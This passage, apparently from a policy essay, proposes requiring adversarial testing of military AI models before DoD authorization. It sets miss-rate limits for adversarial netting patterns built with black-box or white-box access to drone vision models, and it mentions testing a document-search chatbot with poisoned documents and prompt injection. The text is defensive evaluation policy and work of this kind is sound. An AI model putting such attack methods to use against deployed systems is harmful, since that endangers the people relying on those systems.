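| Remaining risk | The authorizing official accepts it in writing, or sends the decision higher if a result exceeds its limit | DoD's 2022 instruction on who accepts risk; DoD's risk guide, which calls for escalation when a system misses its thresholds |

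Testing against several attackers deals with much of the pass-mark problem. The official might set a limit of 20% for random netting, 40% for a pattern designed using 10,000 of the model's answers and 60% for a pattern designed using its parameters. If the enemy could plausibly capture the hardware, the contractor shouldn't be allowed to skip the test that uses the parameters.

T&E staff would carry out the outdoor tests, because they have the trucks, aircraft and test ranges. An accreditor could approve their method. The authorization process would only have to ensure that the result exists and applies to the current version, and that the official has read it or has a summary that includes the assumptions about the attacker.

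The requirement shouldn't apply to every model, because some, such as a program that sorts maintenance records, are unlikely targets for attacks like printed netting. DoD could start with models that influence the use of force, following the idea in section 1533 of matching the assessment to the risk. Tests of a chatbot that searches internal documents would use different attacks. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief suggests testing with poisoned documents and prompt injection, and setting clear thresholds for pausing or removing a tool.

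A bad result wouldn't have to ground the drones. If version 7 missed 70% of vehicles under the strongest attack, the official could issue an ATO with conditions, such as having operators watch the video themselves wherever the enemy might have netting. If a unit needed the drones before anyone could finish the outdoor test, the official could put the test on the POA&M with a date.
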